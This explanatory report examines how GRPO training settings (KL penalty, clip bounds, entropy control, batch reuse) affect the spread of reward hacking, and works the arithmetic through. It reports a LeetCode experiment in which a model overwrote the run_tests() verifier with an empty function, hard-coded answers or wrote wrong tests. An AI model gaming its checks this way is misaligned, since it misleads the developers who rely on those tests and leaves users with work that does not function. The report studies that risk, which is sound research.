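# How KL penalties, clip bounds and entropy settings affect the spread of reward hacking in language-model training

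## Which training settings are in question, and what does it mean for an exploit to spread?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, an answer checker or a test suite scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Large-scale training of this kind produced reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

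A program can only score what it checks, so a model sometimes stumbles on a response that earns the reward without doing the intended task. This is called an exploit, and producing exploits is called reward hacking. Training reinforces exploits as well as good answers, so an exploit that begins as a rare accident can become the model's usual behaviour.

Four settings affect how quickly an exploit spreads. The KL penalty penalises the model for diverging from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The upper clip bound limits how far one batch of answers can raise the probability of a token (a word or word fragment). Entropy control is any method that keeps the model from concentrating probability on a few continuations. The fourth setting is the number of updates that training makes on one batch before sampling a new one. Developers choose these values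 mostly for stability and exploration.

### From prompt to update

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a programming problem from LeetCode. The model samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, typically between 16 and 64. The checker gives each rollout a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), then scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

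$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

If 8 of 16 rollouts pass, each passing rollout has an advantage of +1 and each failing rollout has an advantage of −1. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. If only one passes, its advantage is well above +1 because the group's standard deviation is small.

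GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A thousand-token response may have passed because of one line, but the update still pushes up the probability of all thousand tokens. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trained a second network to estimate how promising the response was at each token. DeepSeek's researchers dropped that network because it was typically about as large as the model itself and hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. This saves a lot of memory and compute, but GRPO can distinguish the tokens that mattered only statistically, over many rollouts.

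Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It may do this one or more times per batch. The adjusted model then samples the next batch.

### The GRPO objective

The objective starts from a score for each token, where $i$ numbers the rollouts in a group and $t$ the tokens in a rollout:

$$s_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}$$

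The quantity that training tries to increase, $J(\theta)$, is the average of these scores, taken first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts of the group, and finally over prompts:

$$J(\theta)=\underset{\text{prompts}}{\text{mean}}\ \ \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\ \ \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\ \ s_{i,t}$$

The probability ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout. A ratio of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely since then. The objective multiplies the ratio by the advantage, so training tends to raise the ratio for tokens in good rollouts and lower it for tokens in bad ones.

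Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio past a set bound. For a token with a positive advantage, the term grows with the ratio until the ratio reaches the upper clip bound, $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, and is flat above it. For a negative advantage, the term is flat below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. DeepSeek's version used a single ε for both sides, and researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University separated the two in *DAPO* (2025). The derivation in *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) shows that a token beyond the upper bound adds nothing to the reward part of the gradient, while the KL term still acts on it. If the sampling model and the training model are identical, the ratio is exactly 1 for every token on the first update after sampling, so clipping has no effect. It matters only when training makes several updates on a batch, or when the batch comes from a slightly older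 model.

The last term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GRPO estimates it for each token as

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the token's probability under the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the reference model. The estimate is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For a token that has climbed from 0.01 in the reference model to 0.5, it comes to about 2.9. The weight β sets the price: at β = 0.04 the token costs the objective about 0.12, and at β = 0.0001 about 0.0003. Earlier practice subtracted the penalty from the reward itself. DeepSeek's researchers put it directly in the objective, so that it would not complicate the advantage.

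The clip measures change from the model that sampled the current batch, so its starting point moves forward with every batch. It slows a change but never opposes it, and a token's probability can change by any amount over enough small steps. A KL penalty against a fixed reference model keeps pulling the model towards the same place however long training runs. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clipped objective along with a KL penalty, but that penalty measured drift from the previous policy (the model as a chooser of actions) rather than from a fixed reference model. It did worse than clipping in the paper's experiments.

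Policy entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At a given position, it equals $-\sum p\log p$ over those tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while a split of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.056. The formula has no entropy term, but some recipes add an entropy bonus to the objective to reward higher entropy. Others try to raise entropy indirectly, through the clip bounds or the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution from which the model draws its tokens.

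### An exploit in a LeetCode task

*Steering RL Training*, a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, gives a clean example of hacking that starts from almost nothing. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the tasks were medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt told the model to write its solution as a method of a class and mentioned that a function named `run_tests()` would evaluate it. That function held the real test cases, but if the model's answer also defined a function named `run_tests()`, that definition replaced the original. The prompt did not mention this loophole.

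The trained models used the loophole in several ways. Some wrote a `run_tests()` function that returned without running any tests. Others hard-coded the answers to a few cases and checked only those, printed values instead of comparing them, or wrote wrong test cases to match a wrong solution. The project counted a response as reward hacking when it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. If a response solved the problem but also overwrote the tests, the project classed it separately as a correct answer with an attempted hack.

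Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. It was trained using GRPO for 200 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, and in every run hacking became dominant after roughly 80 to 100 steps. On held-out problems, where the function's name was varied so that memorising it would not help, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases they solved the problem but still overwrote the tests. Models trained the same way without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, which rules out mere confusion about the prompt as the explanation.

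According to the project's summary, the model discovered the loophole in 80 to 100 steps, but that period covers two processes. This report uses "discovery" more narrowly, to mean the first time the model samples an exploit during training. "Amplification" is the growth of the exploit's probability after the model has sampled it and the checker has rewarded it. If the project's batch size of 256 counts rollouts, then at the untrained rate of 0.09% each step has about a one in five chance of containing a hack or an attempt, and there is a nine in ten chance that one appears within ten steps. The first rewarded exploit may come somewhat later, since the 0.09% includes failed attempts, but amplification probably still took up most of the 80 to 100 steps. This is an inference from the published rates, as the project did not time the first exploit.

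Discovery depends on how probable the exploit is and how many rollouts the model samples, so entropy and temperature can affect it. Clip bounds and repeated updates affect an exploit only after a rollout containing it has earned a reward.

Training can amplify hacking without a successful hack. A correct solution that also overwrites the tests earns the full reward, and the update reinforces its `run_tests()` definition along with the rest of the answer. The project found this while testing a remedy that used a perfect detector to remove every hacking rollout from the data before the update. Hacking still rose to 0.9%, because attempted hacks in otherwise correct answers persisted and grew.

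Hacking onset is the training step at which the share of hacked rollouts passes a stated threshold, such as one half. *Steering RL Training* instead defined onset as the step at which hacked rollouts outnumber correct ones. On hard problems, where many rollouts fail, that can come much earlier. If 30% of rollouts are hacked, 20% are correct and the rest fail, the run has reached onset by this definition but is still well short of one half. Onset steps from different experiments are comparable only when the experiments define onset the same way.

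### The running example

The arithmetic for the four settings is easier to follow if we reduce the exploit to a single choice. Many exploits have a point where the response could either start the exploit or not. In the LeetCode case, that point might come just after the solution class ends, where the response can stop or go on to define `run_tests()`. The exploit token is the low-probability token that starts the exploit.

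Suppose that the model picks this token with probability 0.01 and that the prompt's group has 16 rollouts. Suppose also that the problem is hard, so that every honest attempt fails, and that every rollout with the exploit token passes. The chance that a group contains at least one exploit is

$$1-0.99^{16}\approx 0.149,$$

or about 15%. More than nine in ten of those groups contain exactly one exploit. The other 85% of groups contain only failures, have zero advantage throughout and teach the model nothing. On this prompt, then, the model gets a positive signal from about one group in seven, and the signal always points to the exploit.

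The 15% depends on the group size and the starting probability. It rises to 28% with groups of 32 and to 47% with groups of 64, the size DeepSeek's researchers used. With Qwen3-4B's starting probability of 0.09%, a group of 16 would contain a hack or an attempted hack 1.4% of the time.

A common refinement, used in *DAPO*, discards groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, and samples replacements until the batch is full. The aim is efficiency, since those groups have no gradient. In the example, this discards exactly the groups without an exploit, so the share of groups containing one rises from 15% to 100%. The effect would be weaker in real batches, which mix many prompts, most of them with some honest successes.

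### What published recipes do, and why

Researchers first added the KL penalty to language-model training to guard against something close to reward hacking. *DeepSeekMath* describes it as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model, a trained network that predicts how good a response is. A policy can learn to fool this network. DeepSeek's researchers still used a reward model, and set the KL coefficient β to 0.04.

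Training recipes that use verifiable rewards then began to omit the KL penalty. The DAPO team considered it unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point anyway when it learns to write long chains of reasoning. The team also replaced the reward model with a simple check of the final answer, because it believed reward models invite hacking. It was more concerned about entropy collapse, since the responses within some groups had become nearly identical in early runs. To counter this, it used clip-higher, which sets the upper clip bound at 0.28 and the lower at 0.2 so that the probability of unlikely tokens can increase more.

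Other recipes followed in dropping the KL penalty, for various reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, did so as common practice, citing DAPO and the earlier GLM-4.5 model among its precedents, and to allow less restricted updates. It reported that removing the penalty "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training", which is the closest any of these recipes comes to claiming that dropping the penalty is safe with respect to hacking. It also adopted clip-higher, to allow larger updates on tokens. *GLM-5* (2026) removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the two graphics processors used for training could not hold the reference model and the trained model at once.

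NVIDIA's researchers instead kept a small KL penalty, β = 0.0001, when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a very long time. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), they reported that it kept entropy up and training stable. They suggested that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models, whereas theirs had already learned to reason before this training began. They also credited the penalty with reducing overfitting to "spurious reward signals", which comes close to describing an exploit. However, their β is 400 times smaller than DeepSeek's, and they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one because the penalty would otherwise dominate the objective. After each reset, the penalty no longer counts the changes already present in the new reference model. If an exploit token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.3 by then, 0.3 becomes the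 new reference point.

Accounts of Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot, differ on whether its training uses a reference policy. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 among those with no KL penalty and no reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the objective of K1.5 and K2 as containing a log ratio to a reference that training repeatedly resets. In both accounts, nothing holds the model to its original starting point, which is what matters for an exploit.

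According to Lambert, models in 2026 train on long tasks with many rounds of tool use, and sampling often runs asynchronously, so the model generating the rollouts can lag behind the model being trained. Lambert says developers now worry most about drift between these two models, more than about drift from the starting model. Lambert also worked on *Tmax* (2026), a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, and reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and that the final recipe set the KL coefficient β to zero.

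*Tmax* replaces the ratio clip with a method that ignores a token once its probability has changed by more than 0.1 in absolute terms. This limit is tight for common tokens but very loose for rare ones. The exploit token in the running example could go from 0.01 to 0.11 before the limit applied, while a ratio bound of 1.28 would apply at 0.0128. The developers chose the method because it trained more stably than GRPO in their pilot runs.

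| Recipe | KL penalty | Limit on each update | Entropy control | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | β = 0.04 | clip, same ε on both sides | none in the objective | 1 |
| *DAPO* | none | clip, 0.2 and 0.28 | clip-higher | 16 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | β = 0.0001, with resets | clip, 0.2 and 0.4 | clip-higher, temperature 1.2, KL penalty | 4 |
| *Olmo 3* | none | clip, upper bound slightly larger | clip-higher | asynchronous |
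| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | none | clip, 0.2 and 0.28 | clip-higher | on-policy |
| *GLM-5*, agent stage | none | ignores tokens outside the bounds | none in the objective | asynchronous |
| Kimi K3, as Lambert describes it | none | ignores tokens outside a log-ratio interval | – | – |
| *Tmax* | none | ignores tokens past a change of 0.1 | temperature 1.0 | up to 4 steps of lag |

The same value can have different effects in different rows. GLM-5's reasoning stage uses DAPO's bounds of 0.2 and 0.28 but trains entirely on-policy, on rollouts from the current model. If that means one update per batch, the ratio stays at 1 and the bounds have no effect. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, which gives the bounds many opportunities to take effect. In the asynchronous recipes, lag has a similar effect to repeated updates, because a token's probability may already have changed by the time its rollout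 reaches the trainer.

Developers keep entropy up mainly through the upper clip bound, and no objective printed in these reports includes an entropy bonus. NVIDIA's researchers found that a higher temperature only delayed entropy collapse.

The move away from the KL penalty rests on the belief, stated by Lambert, that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That may well be true on average, but a verifiable reward does not prevent exploits in an environment like the LeetCode one, where the model rewrote the verifier.

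Developers adopted clip-higher and removed the KL penalty to let rare good solutions become more common. A model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries should learn from that success quickly. But the GRPO objective does not depend on whether the success was honest. A correct program and an empty `run_tests()` receive the same reward, and if each starts at a probability of 0.01 among failures, they also receive the same advantage and are subject to the same clip bounds. It is still unclear how much faster exploits spread under these settings.

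## How fast does one batch reinforce a rare exploit token, and what do repeated updates add?

The running example has a single choice, between the exploit token and an honest one. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With logit $z_E$ for the exploit token and $z_H$ for the honest one, the exploit token's probability $p$ satisfies

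$$p=\frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_H}},\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=z_E-z_H.$$

The quantity on the right is the token's log-odds. It is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and zero at 0.5.

Suppose the model samples the exploit token and the rollout has advantage $A$. A gradient step with learning rate η changes each logit by $\eta A$ times the derivative of $\log p$. That derivative is $1-p$ for the exploit token's logit and $-(1-p)$ for the honest one's. One logit goes up, the other goes down by the same amount, and so

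$$\Delta\,\text{log-odds}=2\eta A(1-p).$$

For a rare token $1-p$ is close to 1, so a sampled exploit gets almost the full push however rare it was. (This η acts directly on two logits. It is not comparable with a language model's learning rate, which acts on billions of shared weights.)

The model must sample the exploit token before training can reinforce it. If it samples the token with probability $p$, the expected rise per rollout is $2\eta A\,p(1-p)$, which is 25 times larger at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.01$. Growth therefore starts slowly and accelerates, since each increase makes the next exploit more likely. With a constant advantage, going from 0.01 to 0.02 would take nearly half the time needed to go from 0.01 to 0.5.

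In GRPO the honest rollouts of the group push too. A failed honest attempt has a negative advantage, so the update makes the honest token less likely and the exploit token more likely. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the factors of $p$ and $1-p$ cancel when we add everything up, and a group of $G$ rollouts changes the log-odds by

$$\Delta\,\text{log-odds}=\frac{2\eta}{G}\sum_{\text{exploits}}A_i.$$

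If an exploit is the only success among 16 rollouts, its advantage is about 3.9 and the rise is 0.48η. With eight exploits and eight failures, the rise is η. Honest successes reduce the rise. If seven honest attempts pass alongside one exploit, the exploit's advantage drops to 1 and the rise to about 0.13η, so exploits should spread fastest on problems that the model cannot otherwise solve.

These formulas assume plain gradient steps, but GRPO training normally uses the AdamW optimiser, which rescales those steps. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) considered AdamW too hard to analyse directly, so in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* they studied two simpler rules, the plain gradient and the natural gradient. The natural gradient multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of η times its advantage, then rescales the probabilities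 to sum to 1. Under this rule, a rare token's odds grow by a constant factor per step on average, with no slow start.

Some evidence suggests that log-odds are the right scale for hacking in real training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulator that shifts the logits of hacked and correct answers on each prompt according to the group-normalised rewards. They fitted it to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the median hacking onset of eight unseen recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Unlike the two-token model, the simulator also includes how an exploit on one prompt affects the model's behaviour on others.

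### The first update on fresh rollouts

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write a token's gradient as a product of four factors:

$$\text{gradient}=\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\cdot A\cdot r\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

The last factor is the direction in the model's weights that makes the token more probable, $r$ is the probability ratio, and the clip factor $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise. At the first update on fresh rollouts, every ratio is 1, so every clip factor is also 1. That update can triple the exploit token's probability whatever the clip bound, because the clip factor depends only on the ratio before the update.

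In real systems, rounding makes this slightly inexact. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Clocks* that low-precision arithmetic could move the ratios by 3 to 13% at the 99th percentile before any update. Processing the rollouts in fixed groups and in the same order removed the error.

Each further update on the same rollout raises the exploit token's probability until the ratio of new to old probability passes the upper clip bound. That increase carries over to the next batch, where the ratio starts at 1 again.

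### 42 batches or 21

Suppose that each update on a rewarded exploit raises the token's probability by 10%. With one update per batch, the number of batches $n$ needed to go from 0.01 to 0.5 satisfies

$$0.01\times1.1^{\,n}\ge0.5,\qquad n\ge\frac{\log 50}{\log 1.1}\approx41.04,$$

so it takes 42 batches.

If training makes several passes over each batch with an upper clip bound of 1.2, the first pass raises the probability ratio to 1.1. That is still below the bound, so the second pass raises it to 1.21. A third pass adds nothing because the ratio is now above the bound. The token's probability therefore grows by 21% per batch and reaches 0.5 after 21 batches.

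| Passes over each batch | Batches needed without a clip | Batches needed with a bound of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 21 |
| 16 | 3 | 21 |

Reusing each batch makes a bigger difference when the steps are small. If each update raises the token's probability by only 2%, the rise takes 198 batches with one update per batch. With ten or more passes it takes 20, because the token then reaches the clip bound in every batch.

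At 10% per update, the 42-batch run and the 21-batch run both make 42 updates on the exploit. Reuse halves the number of fresh batches the model samples, so a developer who reads rollouts to catch hacking has half as many to read before the exploit takes over.

The calculation assumes that every batch contains the exploit. For the running example's single hard prompt, a group of 16 rollouts contains it only 15% of the time at first. If each batch were one such group, the climb would take about 93 batches on average with one update and about 48 with two. With one update, the token's probability would take about 40 batches to pass 0.02. Real batches are much larger. If the same choice came up in all 256 rollouts of a batch, the exploit would appear at least once 92% of the time, which is close to the assumption.

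The estimate of 42 batches also assumes that the exploit's probability grows by 10% with every batch, which cannot continue as it approaches 1. If the log-odds rose by a constant amount instead, reaching 0.5 would take six more batches. However, the group formula gives a push twice as strong when half the rollouts are exploits as when only one is, which would shorten the climb. The two errors partly offset each other, so 42 is a fair estimate for an exploit that appears in every batch, given a 10% growth rate that is only illustrative.

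### A higher learning rate, or more updates per round

A developer can also speed up learning by raising the learning rate. Tripling it would raise the token's probability by about 33% per update instead of 10%, so one update per batch would need 14 batches. Three passes per batch at the original rate would still need 21 batches, because the clip blocks the third pass. A higher learning rate avoids the clip if each batch gets only one update. A later section covers the measured effect of the learning rate on when hacking begins.

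Many recipes divide each batch into mini-batches and make one update on each, so each rollout is used only once. *DAPO* samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and splits the 8,192 responses into 16 mini-batches of 512. A lone exploit in that batch contributes to only one of the 16 updates. Its token's ratio can build up only if other mini-batches also contain the exploit, or if updates on other responses also raise that token's probability. When the batch contains many exploits, the token's ratio may already be past the clip bound by the late mini-batches, in which case the exploits there add nothing.

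Splitting the batch still reinforces a lone exploit more strongly, because the update that contains it averages over 512 responses rather than 8,192. With plain gradient steps at the same learning rate, the exploit's effect on that update is 16 times larger. AdamW offsets part of this increase by rescaling the gradient. In the simplified model of AdamW that Li and colleagues use, the influence of one response is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses in the update, which implies an effect about four times larger.

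With small enough steps, clipping and repeated passes do not change where training comes to rest, according to a proof in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). The clipped update leaves a policy unchanged on average exactly when the plain update does. If the exploit is the only way to earn the reward on a prompt, clipping can delay its takeover but does not create an earlier stopping point. The proof does not cover the noise in a finite batch, which later passes increasingly fit. Whether a batch contains a rare exploit is partly luck, and a second pass trains on the same chance sample again.

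### Stale rollouts

In asynchronous training, the rollouts come from an older copy of the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, express the gap between this copy and the current model as the sum of all updates made since the two last had the same weights. The gap depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates.

An exploit token might have a probability of 0.01 when the model samples a rollout. If three updates on other batches each raise that probability by 10% while the rollout waits, it reaches 0.0133. The ratio is then 1.33 when training reaches the rollout, so a clip bound of 1.2 prevents the rollout from reinforcing the token at all, even with one update per batch. The rule in *Tmax* ignores a token only after its probability changes by 0.1 in absolute terms, so it would still allow the reinforcement. If the token had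 instead become less likely while the rollout waited, its ratio would be below 1 and the upper bound would leave it more room to rise than usual.

Another reason lag slows a growing exploit is that the older copy produces it less often than the current model would. If the exploit's frequency grows 10% per update, a copy four updates behind samples about a third fewer exploits.

### Experiments on reuse and staleness

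In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one, two or four updates per batch, keeping the clip bounds fixed. More updates gave higher rewards in training, but average accuracy on test problems of the same kind improved by less than 1%. The share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. The researchers suggest that overfitting is the reason. The spread of exploits could produce the same gap between training and test results, but they did not look for exploits.

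Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, mostly with eight mini-batch updates per batch. The clip affected no tokens at the first update and more at each later one. Overall, it affected about one token in a thousand at the higher learning rates and fewer than one in five thousand at the lowest. But when they replayed saved checkpoints with batches of 4,096 rollouts, the clipped 0.5% of tokens produced a gradient more than half as large as the whole mini-batch's. A clip that affects few tokens can therefore still hold back a large part of the update. If exploit tokens are among those clipped, the bound may matter more than the small percentages suggest, but Li and colleagues did not identify the clipped tokens.

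Removing the clip made training collapse in about half the time with small batches and about a quarter of the time with large ones. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar problem with DG, a method that doesn't limit how far the model can move. On a task where a small model had to copy a sequence in reverse, four passes over each batch left an error of 48.3%, compared with 2.0% for a single pass.

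Fewer updates per batch are not always safer. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training was stable with two updates per batch, but with one, the reward rose and then collapsed, and the model drifted far from its starting point. They attribute this to the clip, which has no effect with a single update because every ratio is 1. The result does not seem to be general, since the one-update runs in *Two Clocks* show no such collapse.

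Song and colleagues tested stale rollouts by varying the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations (8, 16 or 32). Two Llama models stayed stable when the product of the two settings was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended on the learning rate, and the number of updates between synchronisations had no visible effect on it. Runs collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷.

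Collapse is a poor proxy for reward hacking. Song and colleagues define collapse as a sudden, severe drop in reward, whereas a successful exploit raises the reward and keeps it high, so a run dominated by exploits would count as stable.

None of these experiments measured hacking. Deng and colleagues measured it in 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with known loopholes, recording the step at which half of the rollouts were hacked. They varied model size, prompt order, rollouts per prompt, learning rate and KL penalty, but not the number of updates per batch. The claim that reusing a batch makes an exploit spread in fewer batches is therefore derived, and no experiment described here has tested it.

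## What does raising the upper clip bound change for a rare exploit token?

A fixed bound on the probability ratio lets every token's probability grow by the same percentage per batch, which is a very small absolute increase for a rare token. *DAPO* gives this as its reason for clip-higher. With the usual bound of 1.2, a token at 0.01 stops being pushed up once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would hit the bound only at 1.08, which is impossible, so it can climb to 0.999 without being clipped. *DAPO* concludes that the bound holds back unlikely tokens while letting tokens the model already favours become dominant.

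The team found that tokens clipped at the upper bound had a mean probability below 0.2, and then raised ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28.

This observation is partly arithmetic, since a token with a probability above 0.83 cannot grow by 20%. The same increase in log-odds also raises a rare token's probability by a larger percentage. An increase of 0.3 raises a probability of 0.01 by 35%, one of 0.5 by 15% and one of 0.9 by 3%, and only the first of these exceeds either bound. So the upper bound does limit mainly rare tokens, but the observation doesn't show whether the tokens it stops are useful.

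The team also added its techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics exam. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Ignoring responses over the length limit raised accuracy to 36%, and adding clip-higher raised it to 38%. A softer length penalty and a different way of averaging over tokens together raised it to 42%, and discarding groups with uniform results raised it to 50%. With the techniques added in this order, clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained and discarding uniform groups for 8.

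The team left ε_low at 0.2 because a larger value would drive the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Keeping it at 0.2 also protects exploit tokens. An early attempt at an exploit often fails, and if other responses in the group pass, training lowers the exploit token's probability. For a token that began the batch at a probability of 0.01, clipping stops this push at 0.008.

Raising the upper bound can make an exploit that works in half of the batches slowly grow instead of slowly fade. Suppose each batch moves the token's probability ratio exactly to a bound. One success and one failure then multiply the token's probability by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 under symmetric clipping, and by 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.024 under DAPO's values.

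### 21 batches or 14

In the earlier calculation, with a rise of 10% per pass, only two passes over each batch counted under a bound of 1.2. With a bound of 1.28, the third pass still counts, because it starts from a ratio of 1.21, and it brings the ratio to 1.331. The number of batches needed to go from 0.01 to 0.5 falls from 21 to

$$n\ge\frac{\log 50}{\log 1.331}\approx 13.7,$$

which means 14, a third fewer.

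The size of this saving depends on how the steps happen to line up with the bounds:

| Rise per pass | Passes that count, bound 1.2 | Passes that count, bound 1.28 | Batches, bound 1.2 | Batches, bound 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 13 | 20 | 16 |
| 5% | 4 | 6 | 21 | 14 |
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 21 | 14 |
| 15% | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 25% | 1 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |

Raising the upper clip bound from 1.2 to 1.28 doesn't change how long an exploit takes to spread if each pass raises the token's probability by 15% or 30%, but it halves the time if each pass raises it by 25%. With very small steps and enough passes to reach the bound, the time falls by about a quarter, because log 1.2 is 74% of log 1.28. For an exploit that hits the bound in every batch, a reduction of a quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate.

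Many exploits need more than one unlikely token. If an exploit needs three rare tokens in a row, each token has its own bound, so the probability of the whole sequence can grow by a factor of 1.28³ ≈ 2.10 per batch instead of 1.2³ ≈ 1.73. If each token starts at a probability of 0.1, the sequence starts at 0.001 and needs 9 batches to reach 0.5 at the higher bound and 12 at the lower, which is again a quarter fewer. A longer sequence increases the difference in growth per batch but not the proportion of batches saved.

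### When the bound makes no difference

The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, so if training makes only one update on each batch of fresh rollouts, setting ε_high to 0.2 or 0.28 gives the same run.

In a recipe like DAPO's, which uses each response in only one of 16 mini-batches, the upper clip bound starts to matter when the exploit appears in several mini-batches. At Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09%, a batch of 8,192 responses would contain about seven hacks or attempts, fewer than one for every two mini-batches. At 1%, it would contain about 82, or five per mini-batch. Clip-higher therefore probably has little effect on an exploit at the starting rate and more effect once the rate reaches about 1%.

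A token's probability ratio can also rise past the bound. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes clipping as removing the incentive to move further from the old policy. A step that begins just below the bound can end well above it, as the step from 1.21 to 1.331 does. A clipped token's probability can also keep rising because updates on other responses change the same weights, or because AdamW carries over part of the earlier gradients.

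The effective upper bound can be lower than the configured one. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, before computing the ratio. For a token with probability 0.01, the log-probabilities this format can represent are about 0.03 apart, compared with about 0.0005 for a token with probability 0.9. A true ratio of 1.17 for the rare token can therefore come out as 1.2. They proved that the error inflates the ratio on average, and they observed tokens reaching the upper bound more often and the lower bound less often than with full precision. The rounding thus has the opposite effect to clip-higher, and fixing it gives rare tokens more room without changing ε_high.

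Qi and colleagues report that the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and that the ratio between the two varies most for rare tokens. If a training recipe measures the ratio against the sampling software's probabilities, this mismatch alone may cause an exploit token to reach the bound on the first update.

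### Honest solutions get the same room

Clip-higher helps a rare correct solution as much as an equally rare exploit, so on its own it only makes the model learn both sooner.

When the honest solution is already common, raising the bound helps the exploit more, because the old bound mostly limited the rare token. This can matter on problems the model is still learning to solve. Once nearly every rollout passes, honestly or not, the advantages shrink to nearly zero and the exploit stops growing. If that takes ten batches, an exploit growing by 21% per batch goes from a probability of 0.01 to 0.07, while one growing by 33% reaches 0.17. These figures are too high, since the exploit's advantage shrinks along the way, but the higher bound should still leave the exploit more common.

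Keeping the upper clip bound low hurts learning on hard problems, where the correct solution is itself a rare token sequence. DAPO raised the bound to help in these cases.

### Does more room make learning faster?

Qi and colleagues tested DAPO's argument in a more extreme form. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on DAPO's mathematics problems with bounds of 0.2 and 0.28, then tried removing one or both bounds for tokens the model had sampled with a probability below 0.1. Removing both bounds made training substantially more efficient. Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high but gave no significant gain in efficiency. Removing only the lower bound made early learning much faster, but performance later fell as entropy collapsed. They concluded that for rare tokens the lower bound matters more for efficiency than the upper bound, contrary to the intuition behind clip-higher.

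If lifting the upper bound entirely does so little for rare rewarded tokens, raising it from 1.2 to 1.28 may bring hacking forward by less than the calculated 21 and 14 batches suggest. But results from math problems are an imperfect guide to exploits. A token such as "wait" has a noisy reward because it helps in some solutions and not in others. Defining an empty `run_tests()` function earns the reward nearly every time, so its tokens are more likely to reach the bound in batch after batch.

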